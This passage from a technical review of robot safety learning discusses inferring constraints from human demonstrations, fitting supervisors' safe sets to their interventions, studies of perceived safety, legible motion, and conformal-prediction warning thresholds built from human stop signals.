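| Demonstration (the person drives the robot) | The unsafe set and the risk the person takes | Time and skill for a whole task | Whether the person avoided a place because it was dangerous or because it was out of the way |
| Intervention (the person takes over or removes a hazard) | The mental model and the margin, if the failure set is known | Constant attention | Whether silence means approval or inattention |
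| Stop signal | The edge of what the person tolerates | One button press and a delayed task | What prompted the stop, and how long the person took to react |
| Rating | Perceived safety over a whole run | A questionnaire after each run | Which moment the rating refers to, and how the person uses the scale |
| Image label | The failure set | Seconds per image, but many images | Anything that depends on speed |
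| Correction (the person pushes or steers the robot onto another path) | Which way the behaviour should change | Physical effort, often close to the robot | Whether the person wanted a safer path or just a better one |
| Verbal instruction | The failure set, including failures that have never happened | A sentence | Distances, speeds and exceptions |

The wording of a question can change whether people's answers describe the failure set or the unsafe set. Answers to "Has the robot failed in this picture?" describe the failure set and apply to any robot. If people are instead asked "Is it too late to prevent a failure?", their answers describe the unsafe set, so they depend on how well each person imagines the robot can brake.

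Researchers have developed methods for most of these signals. Some fit a supervisor's mental model to interventions, some tune a controller to ratings, and others learn ℓ from labelled images or language. Giving demonstrations takes the most effort, but people don't have to explain anything.

### Inferring a forbidden state from a detour

If someone takes a longer route than necessary, the shorter route was probably unsafe. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) uses this idea to infer which cells of a grid are unsafe. Every cell on a demonstrated path must be safe. The algorithm also generates paths that it infers to be unsafe, and each of these must contain at least one unsafe cell. A solver then looks for a way to label the cells safe or unsafe that fits all the paths.

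Often many assignments fit. McPherson (2022), in *Towards Mutual Understanding between Mortals and Machines in Motion for Safety*, therefore ranks possible constraints by how well they explain the demonstrations. If moves always have their intended effect, the method works as follows:

1. Assume that the demonstrator's reward is known, for example that they prefer short paths, and that they usually but not always choose well. The probability of a path ξ is e^R(ξ)/Z, where R(ξ) is its total reward and Z is the sum of e^R over all permitted paths.
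2. Take a state that no demonstration enters, and suppose that it is forbidden. The paths through it drop out of the sum, so Z shrinks to Z₊.
3. Compute F = Z₊/Z. This is the probability that a demonstrator who was free to enter the state would have avoided it anyway.
4. Each demonstration is now 1/F times as probable as before. Choose the state with the smallest F, because forbidding it improves the explanation most.
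5. Add that state to the constraints and repeat until the improvement tapers off.

McPherson tested this on 100 simulated trips from the bottom left of a grid to the bottom right. The direct route runs through the middle cell of the bottom row. An unconstrained demonstrator would avoid that cell only 29% of the time, but the simulated demonstrator avoided it on every trip. Assuming the cell is forbidden makes each observed trip about 3.4 times as probable, and all 100 together about 10⁵⁴ times as probable, so the algorithm picks that constraint first.

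After four constraints, the improvement shrinks sharply, and F soon reaches 0.96. Forbidding a state with F = 0.96 makes each trip only about 4% more probable, but it makes a set of 100 trips about 59 times as probable. Forbidding an unvisited state never makes the demonstrations less probable, even if the state is harmless. The algorithm therefore needs a stopping rule, or it would eventually forbid every state the demonstrator did not happen to visit.

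McPherson writes in the main text that the algorithm has recovered the true constraints by the fifth round, but writes in a figure caption that three constraints in the upper half of the grid are hard to infer and that the round with F = 0.96 adds a false one. The caption's explanation is convincing. The demonstrator was travelling along the bottom and had little reason to visit the upper half, so F is close to 1 there whether or not a state is forbidden.

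Demonstrations provide no evidence about places the demonstrator has no reason to go near. Someone who carries plates from the sink to the table, for example, reveals nothing about a stove on the opposite wall. McPherson points out that new tasks can provide this evidence, because a demonstrator who has to cook will show how they behave near the stove. Until then, an engineer should treat the stove's safety as unknown, since it could be dangerous to assume the stove is safe just because the algorithm found no constraint there.

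### Slips and the risk a demonstrator accepts

In the grid, each move had a 10% chance of going in one of the seven other directions. An earlier version of the method, by Scobee and Sastry, assigned probabilities to whole paths, as if demonstrators could choose when to slip. McPherson assigns them to actions instead, because people choose an action before they know its outcome. The ratio F is then computed backwards from the end of the task, where it equals 1:

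F_t(x) = sum over permitted actions a of P(a | x) · exp( average over next states x′ of log F_{t+1}(x′) )

P(a | x) is the probability that the demonstrator would choose a in state x without the new constraint. If moves never slip, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, and F is again the probability of avoiding the forbidden state by chance. Computation grows with problem size at the same rate as in the earlier method.

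When slips are possible, a constraint can also tolerate some risk. McPherson permits an action if its chance of landing in a forbidden state x is at most ψ(x), and proves that the best-fitting ψ(x) is the largest chance of landing in x that any demonstration took. Learning ψ(x) from demonstrations is appealing because people are poor at stating odds but may handle them well in practice.

The estimate is only a lower bound on the risk a person would accept. Moving past a forbidden cell in this grid carries a 1.4% chance of slipping into it, and aiming for the cell carries a 90% chance of entering it. The true threshold was 25%, but the rule infers 1.4% from a demonstrator who walks past the cell. The error doesn't matter here because both thresholds forbid the same moves. If the floor were more slippery and the chance of slipping into the cell were 5%, the inferred threshold would forbid walking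 past it even though the true threshold allows it. The rule also takes the highest risk in the demonstrations, so a single careless move can set the robot's threshold.

### Why the demonstrator's robot matters

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that learning constraints from safe demonstrations recovers the unsafe set, not the failure set, even when the demonstrations are perfect. Entering the unsafe set guarantees failure, so a demonstrator who never fails never enters it. Someone trying to avoid only the obstacle behaves identically to someone trying to avoid the whole unsafe set, so no algorithm can tell from their driving which one they are trying to avoid.

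The proof assumes that the expert has some chance of visiting every safe state, but no real demonstrator does. It also assumes that failure is certain from every state in the unsafe set. When there is wind, that set includes states from which only the worst gusts cause a failure, so a lucky demonstrator can pass through them without failing.

In simulation, Qadri and colleagues trained expert policies to steer a car around a circular obstacle on about 200 routes. One car could change its speed and heading quickly, and the other was about half as agile. The constraint learned for each car resembled the unsafe set that a grid solver computed for it, and was larger for the less agile car. For a very agile car, the unsafe set is almost the same as the obstacle, which may be why earlier researchers thought they were recovering the failure set.

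This matters when an engineer moves a learned constraint to another robot. A constraint learned from a demonstrator with weak brakes makes a robot with better brakes more cautious than it needs to be. The reverse can be dangerous, because the constraint allows distances at which the robot with weaker brakes cannot stop. Qadri and colleagues avoid this danger by treating the learned set as something the new robot must avoid under its own dynamics, which amounts to computing a new unsafe set around it.

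They suggest recovering the failure set by collecting demonstrations on several different robots and keeping only the states that every learned constraint forbids. They have not tested this, and it would need some very agile robots. For example, if two robots brake at 4 and 5 m/s², the states forbidden by both constraints are those forbidden for the robot with better brakes. At 2 m/s, these still extend 0.4 m from the person. It may be easier to show people pictures and ask which ones show failures.

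### Ratings from the rescue experiment

Demonstrations show how people drive a robot, but not how safe they feel when it drives itself. Most researchers measure that with questionnaires. *Analyzing Human Perceptions of a MEDEVAC Robot in a Simulated Evacuation Scenario* (Jordan, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports the ratings from what appears to be the same experiment that Pandey and colleagues used to fit their personal parameter ρ.

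The participants were students. A robot drove an 11-metre route past a bystander to a casualty, then carried the casualty back past the bystander. Each student kept the same role for all six trials. The robot drove itself at 0.3 m/s in two trials and at 0.75 m/s in two others. In the remaining two, a hidden operator drove it at 0.5 m/s.

Speed clearly affected the ratings. On a five-point scale, people rated the fast mode 0.80 points less safe than the slow one and 0.39 points less safe than the remote-controlled one. Because the remote-controlled robot also moved at the middle speed, the experiment can't separate the effect of the operator from that of speed. The original seven-point scale ran from "Unsafe" to "Overly Safe", so it is unclear whether people who gave the top rating were satisfied or thought the robot was too cautious.

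The two papers report different effects of the participant's role on safety ratings. Jordan and colleagues found no significant overall difference between casualties and bystanders (p = 0.415). However, bystanders felt less safe than casualties in the fast mode, and casualties rated individual events as less safe than bystanders did in the remote-controlled mode. In Pandey and colleagues' figures, the bystanders' average overall rating is more than a point higher than the casualties' on the seven-point scale. With about 30 people in each group and the spread they report, a gap that large would normally be highly significant. Neither paper explains the discrepancy, so the effect of role on the overall rating is uncertain.

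The gap in ρ between casualties and bystanders could also reflect which part of the robot's journey they rated, and not only how much closeness they tolerate. Pandey and colleagues fitted ρ to one questionnaire item per person, and the item depended on the person's role. Casualties rated the robot's approach to pick them up, while bystanders rated its return with a passenger on board.

Pandey and colleagues also sorted participants into user types by their fitted safety index. The casualties fell into groups of 13, 11, 3 and 3, with one outlier, and the bystanders into groups of 12, 7, 4, 4 and 2, also with one outlier. If such types exist, a robot could assign a new user to one instead of learning a whole profile. But groups of two to four people are weak evidence for them, and the average index in two of the bystander groups differed by only 0.04. The robot used ρ = 1 for everyone during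 the trials, so the experiment did not test whether personalising ρ makes anyone feel safer.

### Working beside a robot for three days

One session may be too short to learn what people will want from a robot they work with every day. Pereira, Baumann and colleagues, in *Improving Efficiency of Human-Robot Coexistence while Guaranteeing Safety*, had 28 people each do 12 trials over three non-consecutive days. The participants assembled a jigsaw puzzle whose pieces lay at the base of a moving robot arm, so they had to keep reaching into its workspace.

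For 13 participants, the arm stopped whenever they entered a fixed zone around it. The researchers set the zone's width at 0.372 m, the distance a person moving at 2 m/s covers in the 0.186 seconds the system needs to react and stop. For the other 15, the arm continually calculated everywhere the person could reach while it was stopping, and slowed only if it might otherwise still be moving when the person reached it.

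The adaptive arm was idle for a median of 36.2 seconds per trial, compared with 56.6 seconds for the arm with the fixed zone, a reduction of 36%. Participants' completion times did not differ significantly. After one trial, the two groups felt about equally safe. After 12 trials, both felt safer than at the start, but the fixed-zone group felt safer than the adaptive-arm group.

Both systems were designed to stop the arm before a person could touch it, so the gap is in perceived safety. Pereira and colleagues suggest that people preferred an arm that stopped earlier and further away. People may also take longer to get used to the adaptive arm. Of the 15 people who worked with it, 6 agreed that they needed more time to adapt to the robot's behaviour, compared with 1 of 13 in the other group. Testing people only once would have shown the gain in efficiency but not the lower perceived safety.

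The questionnaire items on trust, satisfaction and comfort were too inconsistent with one another to analyse. Laboratories may also distort how safe people feel, a problem studied in the University of Nevada, Reno's *Safety Demand Characteristic* project.

A safety index based only on distance and speed may not be enough to predict the ratings either, because it leaves out whether people can see the robot coming. Haney, Ammons and Choi, in *Perceived safety during human-robot interaction with an autonomous mobile robot* (2026), had 56 people load boxes onto a robot in a virtual warehouse. On a straight path, the robot's speed made no difference to how surprised or afraid they were. On a path that curved around the end of a shelf, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s surprised people more than it did on the straight path (1.72 against 1.28 on a scale from 1 to 6), probably because it was harder to see.

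### Letting users revise their labels

Prabhakar and Billard argue that robots should keep asking people what they consider safe, because a person's idea of safe behaviour changes with experience. In their proposal, users demonstrate or watch a robot's behaviour and label it safe, risky or unsafe, and an algorithm learns a personal safety filter from the labels. Later, users revisit the same demonstrations and change any labels they no longer agree with, and the algorithm learns a new filter. For example, someone might at first accept only slow throws from a robot that tosses them objects, and later relabel the fast throws as safe.

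The case for labels is that most people can't state a numerical limit that depends on how a robot moves, but they can recognise behaviour that worries them. Prabhakar and Billard also argue that teaching should minimise the user's time rather than the amount of data. Relabelling old demonstrations is quicker than giving new ones. The robot can save more time by replaying other users' demonstrations and by asking mainly about behaviour near the current boundary, where the researchers expect opinions to change most.

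This proposal does not include an experiment, but Pereira and colleagues' results fit its premise that tolerance grows with experience, since both groups felt safer after 12 trials. Haney and colleagues found that trust rose and surprise fell over 18 trials. Fear did not change, but it was already close to the bottom of the scale, and participants knew that a virtual robot could not hurt them.

By contrast, Pandey and colleagues conclude that exposure made casualties feel less safe, but they base this on the fitted index, which fell while the direct ratings rose. They describe fitting a single ρ to each person's data from all three modes. If the same ρ also covered both trials in each mode, the index could have changed only because the recorded distances or speeds changed. The fall would then reflect a change in how the robot moved rather than in how people felt about it.

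Exposure could still lower perceived safety in other settings, such as when a robot brakes hard while carrying someone. Prabhakar and Billard's method could in principle handle this, because users can also change a label from safe to unsafe. But a robot that asks mainly about the boundary could miss the change. A patient who is frightened during a slow, gentle transfer may change their mind about behaviour that was far inside the old safe region, so the robot should sometimes ask about cases that seem settled. Replaying other people's demonstrations is also risky, because bystanders and casualties in the rescue experiment judged the fast robot differently.

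A user's label can also change for more than one reason. The user who now accepts fast throws may have learned that the robot aims well, or may want a smaller safety margin. If the next object is a kitchen knife, the designer needs to know whether the user was judging the speed of the throw or the softness of the ball.

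## Fitting a safe set to the moments when a supervisor intervenes

When someone steps in to stop a robot, the robot's log records its position, heading and speed. McPherson and colleagues use these records to estimate how the supervisor thinks the robot moves and how much room the supervisor wants it to leave. They designed the method for people who watch several robots at once and have little attention to spare for false alarms.

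### A supervisor with a private model of the robot

Experiments in cognitive science suggest that people predict how objects will move by running a rough simulation in their heads. McPherson and colleagues assume that supervisors judge a robot's safety in the same way. Their idealized supervisor knows the failure set and has a model of the robot that may be mistaken. Reachability analysis with that model gives the supervisor's private value function, V_S. The supervisor leaves the robot alone until V_S falls to a margin μ, then intervenes.

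People do not step in at exactly the same level every time. The noisy version of the supervisor allows for misjudged distances and varying reaction times by comparing V_S with μ + w, where w is a random error drawn for each judgement from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The model only has to predict when people intervene, and the team does not try to verify that people think this way.

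The model covers only stationary obstacles. *Predicting Stochastic Human Forward Reachable Sets Based on Learned Human Behavior* (2019) points out that it does not provide a judgement for every combined configuration of a robot and a human. In the braking example, the model applies only if the person stands still.

### Finding the belief that fits

Nobody can observe V_S directly, so the team computes a library of candidates in advance, each based on a different assumption about the robot's agility. Suppose the supervisor intervened in the states x₁ to x_p. For each candidate V, the most likely margin and noise are the mean and variance of its values in those states:

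μ̂ = (1/p) Σ V(x_j), σ̂² = (1/p) Σ (V(x_j) − μ̂)²

With these estimates, the likelihood of the observed values is (2πe·σ̂²)^(−p/2). Only σ̂ differs between candidates, so the candidate with the smallest spread σ̂ has the highest likelihood. This makes sense because a person who always intervenes near the same level of their own V_S will produce nearly equal values under the right candidate and scattered values under the others.

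Suppose a person stops the braking robot three times, at the gaps d and speeds v in the table. The two candidates both have the form V = d − v²/(2a), where a is the braking rate. One uses a believed rate of 2.5 m/s², and the other uses the true rate of 5 m/s².

| Intervention | V if a = 2.5 | V if a = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 m at 2 m/s | 1.1 m | 1.5 m |
| 1.1 m at 1 m/s | 0.9 m | 1.0 m |
| 2.8 m at 3 m/s | 1.0 m | 1.9 m |
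| Mean (μ̂) | 1.0 m | 1.47 m |
| Spread (σ̂) | 0.08 m | 0.37 m |

The observed values are about 92 times as likely under the false belief as under the true one, so the method's estimate is that this person underrates the brakes and wants a margin of a metre. For this robot, the calculation is equivalent to fitting a straight line to the gaps plotted against squared speed, with slope 1/(2a) and intercept μ. If a can take any value, the best fit is a braking rate of about 2.4 m/s² and a margin of 0.96 m.

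The likelihood is computed from values of V, though, not from the states themselves. Expressing the second candidate in tens of metres would shrink its spread from 0.37 to 0.037 and give it the highest likelihood, without changing its safe set. The candidates therefore need a common scale, which they have if the engineer computes them all from the same margin function ℓ.

Even then, a candidate can fit best because its V is flat. For example, a candidate might model a Dubins car as unable to turn. When that car is heading for the centre of a round obstacle, its worst margin is minus the obstacle's radius at any distance. If a supervisor only saw cars approach head-on, this candidate's values would have no spread and would fit perfectly. McPherson and colleagues prevent this by also requiring μ to be at least zero, so that a set of large negative values fits badly.

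### Supervisors who overrate the robot

To guard against a supervisor who thinks the robot is more agile than it is, the team proposes a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data. This prior gives zero probability to any candidate whose unsafe set does not fully cover the true one. For the braking robot, it rules out every candidate whose value of a is above 5 m/s². Because μ also cannot be negative, the fitted safe set always lies inside the physical one.

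The prior is a safeguard, but it does not make the estimate of the supervisor's beliefs more accurate. If a supervisor wrongly believes the brakes can deliver 10 m/s², the method can at best attribute the true braking rate to them. The robot is then physically safe, but the engineer does not learn that the supervisor might react too late in an emergency.

### Supervising cars on a screen

McPherson and colleagues recruited 12 people aged 18 to 29 to supervise simulated Dubins cars, which drove at 3 units per second and turned at up to 1 radian per second. The experiment had three phases:

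1. Each participant drove a car with the keyboard for a minute, to get a feel for how it handled.
2. Participants watched cars drive toward an obstacle and decided when to step in. The team used these interventions to fit each person's margin and believed turning rate, which could be anywhere from 0 to 3 radians per second. One participant's best fit was 0.75, so this person thought the cars were less agile than they were.
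3. Participants supervised teams of cars that crossed the screen among ten obstacles. A car detected an obstacle and steered around it 80% of the time, and otherwise drove on as if nothing were there. The participant could click on an obstacle to remove it.

In the third phase, supervisors lost half as many points for removing an obstacle as for a crash. A new obstacle appeared elsewhere after each removal, so trying to clear the screen was useless. The team counted an intervention as unnecessary if every car near the removed obstacle had already detected it.

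Each participant supervised three kinds of team. Cars with the standard set used the true dynamics and began to swerve at the last physically safe moment. Cars with the learned set swerved where the participant's V_S fell to μ. Cars with the conservative set used the true dynamics but treated every obstacle as twice its size. Under all three sets, the cars avoided every obstacle they had detected, so the comparison concerns perceived safety.

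In this experiment, the team excluded anyone whose learned set was less cautious than the standard one, rather than applying the prior. The analysis covers 11 people, so the rule apparently removed one. The results therefore do not show how the method works for supervisors who overrate a robot.

The model also predicted needless interventions in the third phase. If a person intervened in a state inside a car's safe set, the car could enter that state even after detecting the obstacle, and the person would then intervene needlessly. The number of needless interventions should therefore be proportional to the number of such states.

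| Safe set | Phase 2 interventions inside it | Predicted, relative to standard | Needless interventions per trial | Observed, relative to standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 397 of 440 | 100% | 12.54 | 100% |
| Learned | 220 of 440 | 55.4% | 7.31 | 58.3% |
| Conservative | 115 of 440 | 29% | 4.68 | 37.3% |

The learned set (p = 0.0328) and the conservative set (p < 0.01) both led to significantly fewer needless interventions than the standard set. The conservative set averaged fewer than the learned set, though the difference was not significant, and it required no data about the supervisor.

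Trust was not significantly higher with the learned set than with the standard one (p = 0.21), and participants showed no clear preference between the learned and conservative sets (p = 0.8). The learned set gave 9 of the 11 people shorter detours than the conservative set, which McPherson and colleagues had expected them to like. The researchers suggest that participants cared more about being able to tell what the cars were doing. The paper does not compare the numbers of completed trips, so the effect of the wider detours on those numbers is unclear.

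The predictions were fairly close, but they are a weaker test of the model than they seem. The figure of 220 is half of 440 by assumption, because the learned boundary runs through the mean of each person's intervention values and about half of the interventions should fall on each side. The same would be true of a boundary based on plain distance. The agreement supports the idea that people intervene around some boundary, with noise, but does not show that a mistaken belief about turning determines its shape.

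The first row of the table also shows that 43 of the 440 interventions, about one in ten, came when the car could no longer avoid the obstacle. The idealized supervisor never waits that long. Participants could still delete the obstacle on the screen, but a supervisor who could only take over the steering would have been too late.

### Why extra margin did as well

A margin gives the same boundary as a larger failure set, so the conservative set is the one the model would assign to a supervisor who knows exactly how the cars turn and wants a wide margin.

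A mistaken belief about how fast the car turns changes the boundary differently. By the same geometry as for the earlier Dubins car, a car heading for the centre of an obstacle with a radius of 1 unit must start to turn at least 2.65 units from the centre. A supervisor who believes that the car turns at 0.75 radians per second will want it to start at 3 units. Doubling the obstacle's radius raises the distance to 4 units and also moves the boundary outward at the sides, where the mistaken belief leaves it 1 unit from the centre. Interventions from several directions can therefore distinguish a mistaken belief from an added margin, even if every car drives at the same speed.

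Of the 11 fitted sets, three resembled the standard set, three resembled the conservative one, and five required gradual turns that began early. This variety is the best argument for fitting a separate set to each person, because a single margin will be too wide for some people and too narrow for others.

The comparison also put the learned set at a disadvantage, because its cars didn't swerve until they reached the level at which the supervisor would already have intervened half the time. Only 26% of the recorded interventions fell inside the conservative set. Assuming normal noise, the learned set would have matched that figure if its cars had swerved at μ + 0.64σ. A fairer test would set both boundaries so that the same share of interventions falls inside each set, then compare the lengths of the detours.

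### What the proof assumes

McPherson and colleagues prove that an idealized supervisor never intervenes needlessly if the robots start avoiding detected obstacles at the edge of that supervisor's own safe set. A robot that has detected an obstacle then stays inside the set. If the supervisor sees a robot outside the set, the robot must have failed to detect the obstacle, so the intervention is necessary.

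The argument requires that the robots use the supervisor's exact set, that they can physically stay inside it, and that the supervisor is not noisy. A noisy supervisor sometimes intervenes while V_S is still above μ, so some needless interventions remain even with a perfect estimate of V_S.

The remedy is to make the robot act earlier, at a level α above μ. At α = μ, half of the recorded interventions would lie inside the robot's set. The share falls to about 16% at μ + σ and about 2% at μ + 2σ. For the person in the braking example, a robot moving at 2 m/s and using μ + 2σ should start to brake at a gap of about 1.96 m instead of 1.8 m. The extra distance is small because the person intervenes consistently. If the spread were 0.37 m, the robot would have to brake about 0.74 m earlier.

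Even a small share can add up, because the model draws a new error for every judgement. If a robot skirts an obstacle at μ + 2σ while the supervisor judges it ten times, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one needless intervention is about 21%. Repeated judgements also affect the estimate of μ. A supervisor who keeps checking an approaching robot will step in at the first error large enough to trigger an intervention. This tends to happen before V_S reaches μ, so the fitted margin is larger than the one the person has in mind.

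### Silence, stakes and the robot's record

The estimator uses only the moments when someone intervened. Suppose one supervisor stops nearly every approach at a gap of 1.8 m, while another stops only one in ten. If their interventions occur in the same states, the estimator fits the same safe set to both, although the second supervisor is more tolerant.

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, also learn from the moments when people do nothing. In their model, a person who would prefer action a in state s intervenes with probability

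Φ( Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a′) − c )

where Q is how good an action is for the task, the average is over the actions that the person expects from the robot, c is the effort of intervening, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the person's action is better by 3 and c is 2, the probability is 84%. If c is 4, it is 16%. The model also accounts for the stakes. People are more likely to step in when a robot arm moves quickly toward a glass jar than toward a plastic one, because a collision would do more harm. In the reachability model, the two jars differ only if ℓ distinguishes between them.

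In a test with 10 people and a real robot arm that had to fit a block through a hole, this model predicted interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds. But the model does not produce a safe set, and people may intervene because their own action is quicker rather than safer. The model also assumes that people have an accurate idea of what the robot will do, whereas McPherson and colleagues set out to measure how wrong people are about the robot's dynamics.

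Both models treat the person's threshold as fixed, but it may depend on how well the robot has performed. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm as it placed coloured shapes into matching holes. Without help, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of trials for half of the participants and in 25% for the others. People corrected the more competent arm earlier, although the team had expected them to trust it and correct it late. They needlessly corrected 9.8% of the competent arm's good attempts, compared with 2.0% for the other arm. They missed 2.8% of the competent arm's failures and 11.3% of the other arm's.

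Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. Fatigue may also have contributed, since the poor arm needed correcting in three trials out of four. The mistakes were misplaced shapes, not collisions, so the effect could differ when safety is at stake. If it does carry over, a margin fitted to a clumsy early version of a robot will be too small for the improved one, and needless interventions could increase as the robot gets better. Refitting the margin after each major update would then make sense.

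### Motion that shows the robot is safe

A car that swerves only when it reaches the supervisor's boundary moves, until then, exactly like a car that has not detected the obstacle. The supervisor therefore has to decide whether to intervene just as the first evidence of detection appears. McPherson identifies this as one reason why needless interventions remained in the experiment. The thesis proposes that robots choose motions that show earlier that they are safe, using a method from *An Efficient Understandability Objective for Dynamic Optimal Control* (McPherson and Sastry, 2021).

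The method assumes an observer who compares two explanations of the robot's motion u. Under H₀, the robot is unaware of the obstacle and minimises a cost J₀, which covers its effort and its final distance from the goal. Under H₁, it minimises J₁, which also penalises being near the obstacle. The observer considers cheaper motions exponentially more likely, so P(u | H_i) = e^(−J_i(u))/Z_i, where Z_i makes the probabilities sum to 1. The ratio of the two probabilities is

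P(u | H₀) / P(u | H₁) = (Z₁/Z₀) · e^(J₁(u) − J₀(u))

The robot's choice of motion does not affect Z₀ or Z₁, so the most convincing motion minimises J₁ − J₀. This motion scores well for a robot that is avoiding the obstacle and badly for one that is unaware of it. An earlier method had to compute the equivalent of Z, which involves every possible motion, so it was too slow for a car to use while driving. Minimising J₁ − J₀ is about as hard as planning an ordinary path.

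The robot also has to complete its task, so the full objective is (1 + α)J₁ − J₀, where α is now the weight on the task. The robot replans as it moves and raises α each time, so that it signals its intention early and becomes more efficient later. In a simulation with one goal on the left and one on the right, a robot heading for the right goal took three times as long to move 2 units to the right on the ordinary path as on the communicative path.

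The thesis's obstacle example involves a Dubins car, and there the method turns out to do something simpler. J₁ is J₀ minus a₃K, where K is the squared distance from the obstacle added up over time and a₃ is a weight. The difference J₁ − J₀ is then just −a₃K. The goal has dropped out, and a car that minimised only this difference would simply flee from the obstacle. With α included, the objective becomes α times

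J₀ − (1 + 1/α)·a₃K

This is ordinary avoidance with a larger weight on distance, twice as large if α = 1. So in this example, the robot shows awareness of an obstacle by staying farther away from it, much as it did with the conservative set.

McPherson did not test these motions on people. The method treats the obstacle as a penalty that the car can trade against effort and progress, so it does not guarantee physical safety, and a robot that used it would still need a safety filter. McPherson leaves the extension to hard constraints for future work.

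Studies of legible motion, which is designed to reveal a robot's intention early, give mixed support to the idea. Wang and colleagues tested legible motion and found no significant effect on how accurately people predicted the arm's failures. With only 10 people in each condition, they could have missed a modest effect.

In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026), 45 participants walked back and forth along a hallway while a mobile robot came the other way. They moved more smoothly, and found the robot more competent and less demanding, when its motion signalled the side on which it would pass rather than its destination. In a hallway, the destination is obvious, and people mainly need to know how to get past.

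A study with another 45 people tested the effect of distraction. Legible motion still helped people move smoothly when they were distracted, but it did not consistently improve their ratings.

Goyal and colleagues represent inattention by dividing each intention's cost by a number λ before calculating what the observer believes. If the motion's cost is 2 lower under the true intention than under the only alternative, an attentive observer (λ = 1) is 88% sure of the true intention, while a distracted one (λ = 4) is 62% sure. A supervisor watching ten robots will be closer to the distracted observer, so each robot may have to exaggerate its motion more than it would for someone watching only that robot.

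## Setting a safety boundary from stop signals and ratings

Fitting a supervisor's safe set with McPherson and colleagues' method requires a model of how the robot moves and a description of the obstacles. An engineer may lack both for a drone that steers by camera. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs neither. A person watches runs of the robot's policy and stops any that look unsafe. The method stores the state at each stop and warns when the robot later comes close to a stored state. It decides how close is too close using conformal calibration, a statistical way of setting a threshold from ranked past scores.

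### Thresholds from ranks

Suppose that each of N past failures has a score, and that the next failure will have one too. The N + 1 scores are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is no larger than the kth smallest past score is k/(N + 1), or more if there are ties. To miss at most a share ε of failures, the engineer sets the threshold at the kth smallest past score, where

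k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

With 25 stopped runs and a miss rate of 20%, the threshold is the 21st smallest score, because 26 × 0.8 = 20.8, which rounds up to 21. The score of a new failure is at or below this threshold with a probability of at least 21/26, or about 81%.

This works for any distribution of scores, even if the score distinguishes safe states from unsafe ones poorly. But k cannot exceed N, so the lowest miss rate the engineer can promise is 1/(N + 1). With 25 stopped runs, that is 3.8%, and promising 1% takes 99 runs. An earlier method, *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, also tunes a warning system to a miss rate ε with as few as 1/ε data points. It requires a predefined safety score, whereas Feldman and colleagues build the score from the stops.

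### Distance to the nearest stopped state

The score of a state x is its distance to the most similar stopped state:

s(x) = min over i of d(x_i, x)

where x₁ to x_N are the stopped states and d is any measure of dissimilarity. To get past scores, the method computes the distance from each stopped state to its nearest neighbour among the others. The kth smallest of these distances is the threshold r, and the robot raises a warning whenever s(x) ≤ r.

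Engineers usually set data aside for calibration, because a classifier looks better than it is on the data used to build it. Feldman and colleagues prove that this score doesn't need separate calibration data. A strictly fair ranking would also count the new state as a possible neighbour of each stopped state. That could only shorten the stored distances, so leaving the new state out can only raise the threshold and enlarge the warning region. If there are no ties and d is symmetric, the average share of failures caught exceeds the requested share by at most 2/(N + 1). With 25 stops and an allowed miss rate of 20%, the region catches between 80% and 88% of failures on average.

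Suppose a person stops five approaches at 2 m/s, at gaps of 1.5, 1.7, 1.8, 1.9 and 2.3 m, and the engineer accepts a miss rate of one in three. Then k = 4. The distances from each stop to the nearest other stop are 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 m. The fourth smallest is 0.2 m, so the warning region runs from 1.3 to 2.5 m.

A robot 1 m from the person triggers no warning, because the person stopped every run before the gap got that small. A robot approaching from farther away still triggers a warning, because it has to cross the warning region first. But if someone steps out 1 m in front of the robot, there is no warning.

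Adding data from safe runs can fix this. The score then becomes

s(x) = min over i of d(x_i, x) − min over j of d(y_j, x)

where the y_j are states from runs that the person did not stop. Suppose the closest of these was at a gap of 2.6 m, and d is the squared distance. The five past scores are then −1.17, −0.80, −0.63, −0.48 and 0.07, so the threshold is −0.48 and the region covers every gap up to about 1.91 m. It now includes the gap of 1 m, which is much closer to the stopped states than to the safe ones. The same calibration still applies, because subtracting the distance to the safe data only changes the measure of dissimilarity.

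With several state variables, using ordinary distance makes the region a union of balls around the stopped states. Using squared distances and safe data makes it a union of polyhedra, which a motion planner can treat as obstacles.

The miss rate holds for any choice of distance d, but the number of false alarms depends on it. If a state includes both position and speed, the engineer has to decide what difference in speed counts as much as one metre of distance. A learned encoder can supply better features, as long as its training data excludes the stopped states. Engineers can use the same ranking argument to set thresholds for safety filters in a world model's latent space.

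### From single states to whole runs

The robot checks its state many times during a run, and successive states are far from independent, but each failing run has only one stop. The alarm is silent at the stop in at most a share ε of failing runs, so it is silent throughout the run in at most that share. If a share β of all runs fail, at most εβ of all runs fail without warning. For example, if 52% of runs fail and ε is 20%, at most 10.4% of all runs fail without warning. An engineer who can tolerate failures without warning in a share η of all runs can set ε to η/β.

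The proof allows the first warning to come in the same time step as the stop, which is too late if people stop the robot only when it touches something. Feldman and colleagues suggest that people stop runs early, or that engineers store the state from several steps before the failure.

### Testing the warnings on simulated drones

The first test used a simulated quadcopter with nine state variables. Its policy used model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead and carries out only the first step of each plan. The planner was not given the obstacles' locations, and 52% of its runs hit one. The simulator ended a run at each collision, so no human judgment was involved. The team collected 25 collisions, chose a miss rate of 20% and ended each new run at the first warning. None of the 50 new runs collided. The first version of *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback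 using Conformal Prediction*, from January 2025, reported two collisions in 50 runs. Both collision rates are below the 10.4% bound.

False alarms matter too, because an alarm that sounded in every run would also have prevented every collision. The team repeated the data collection 20 times and tested each resulting alarm on 500 runs. The score that used both stopped and safe states produced fewer false alarms than scores that used only one kind. The score that used only safe states worked badly because a new run can start far from every recorded safe run.

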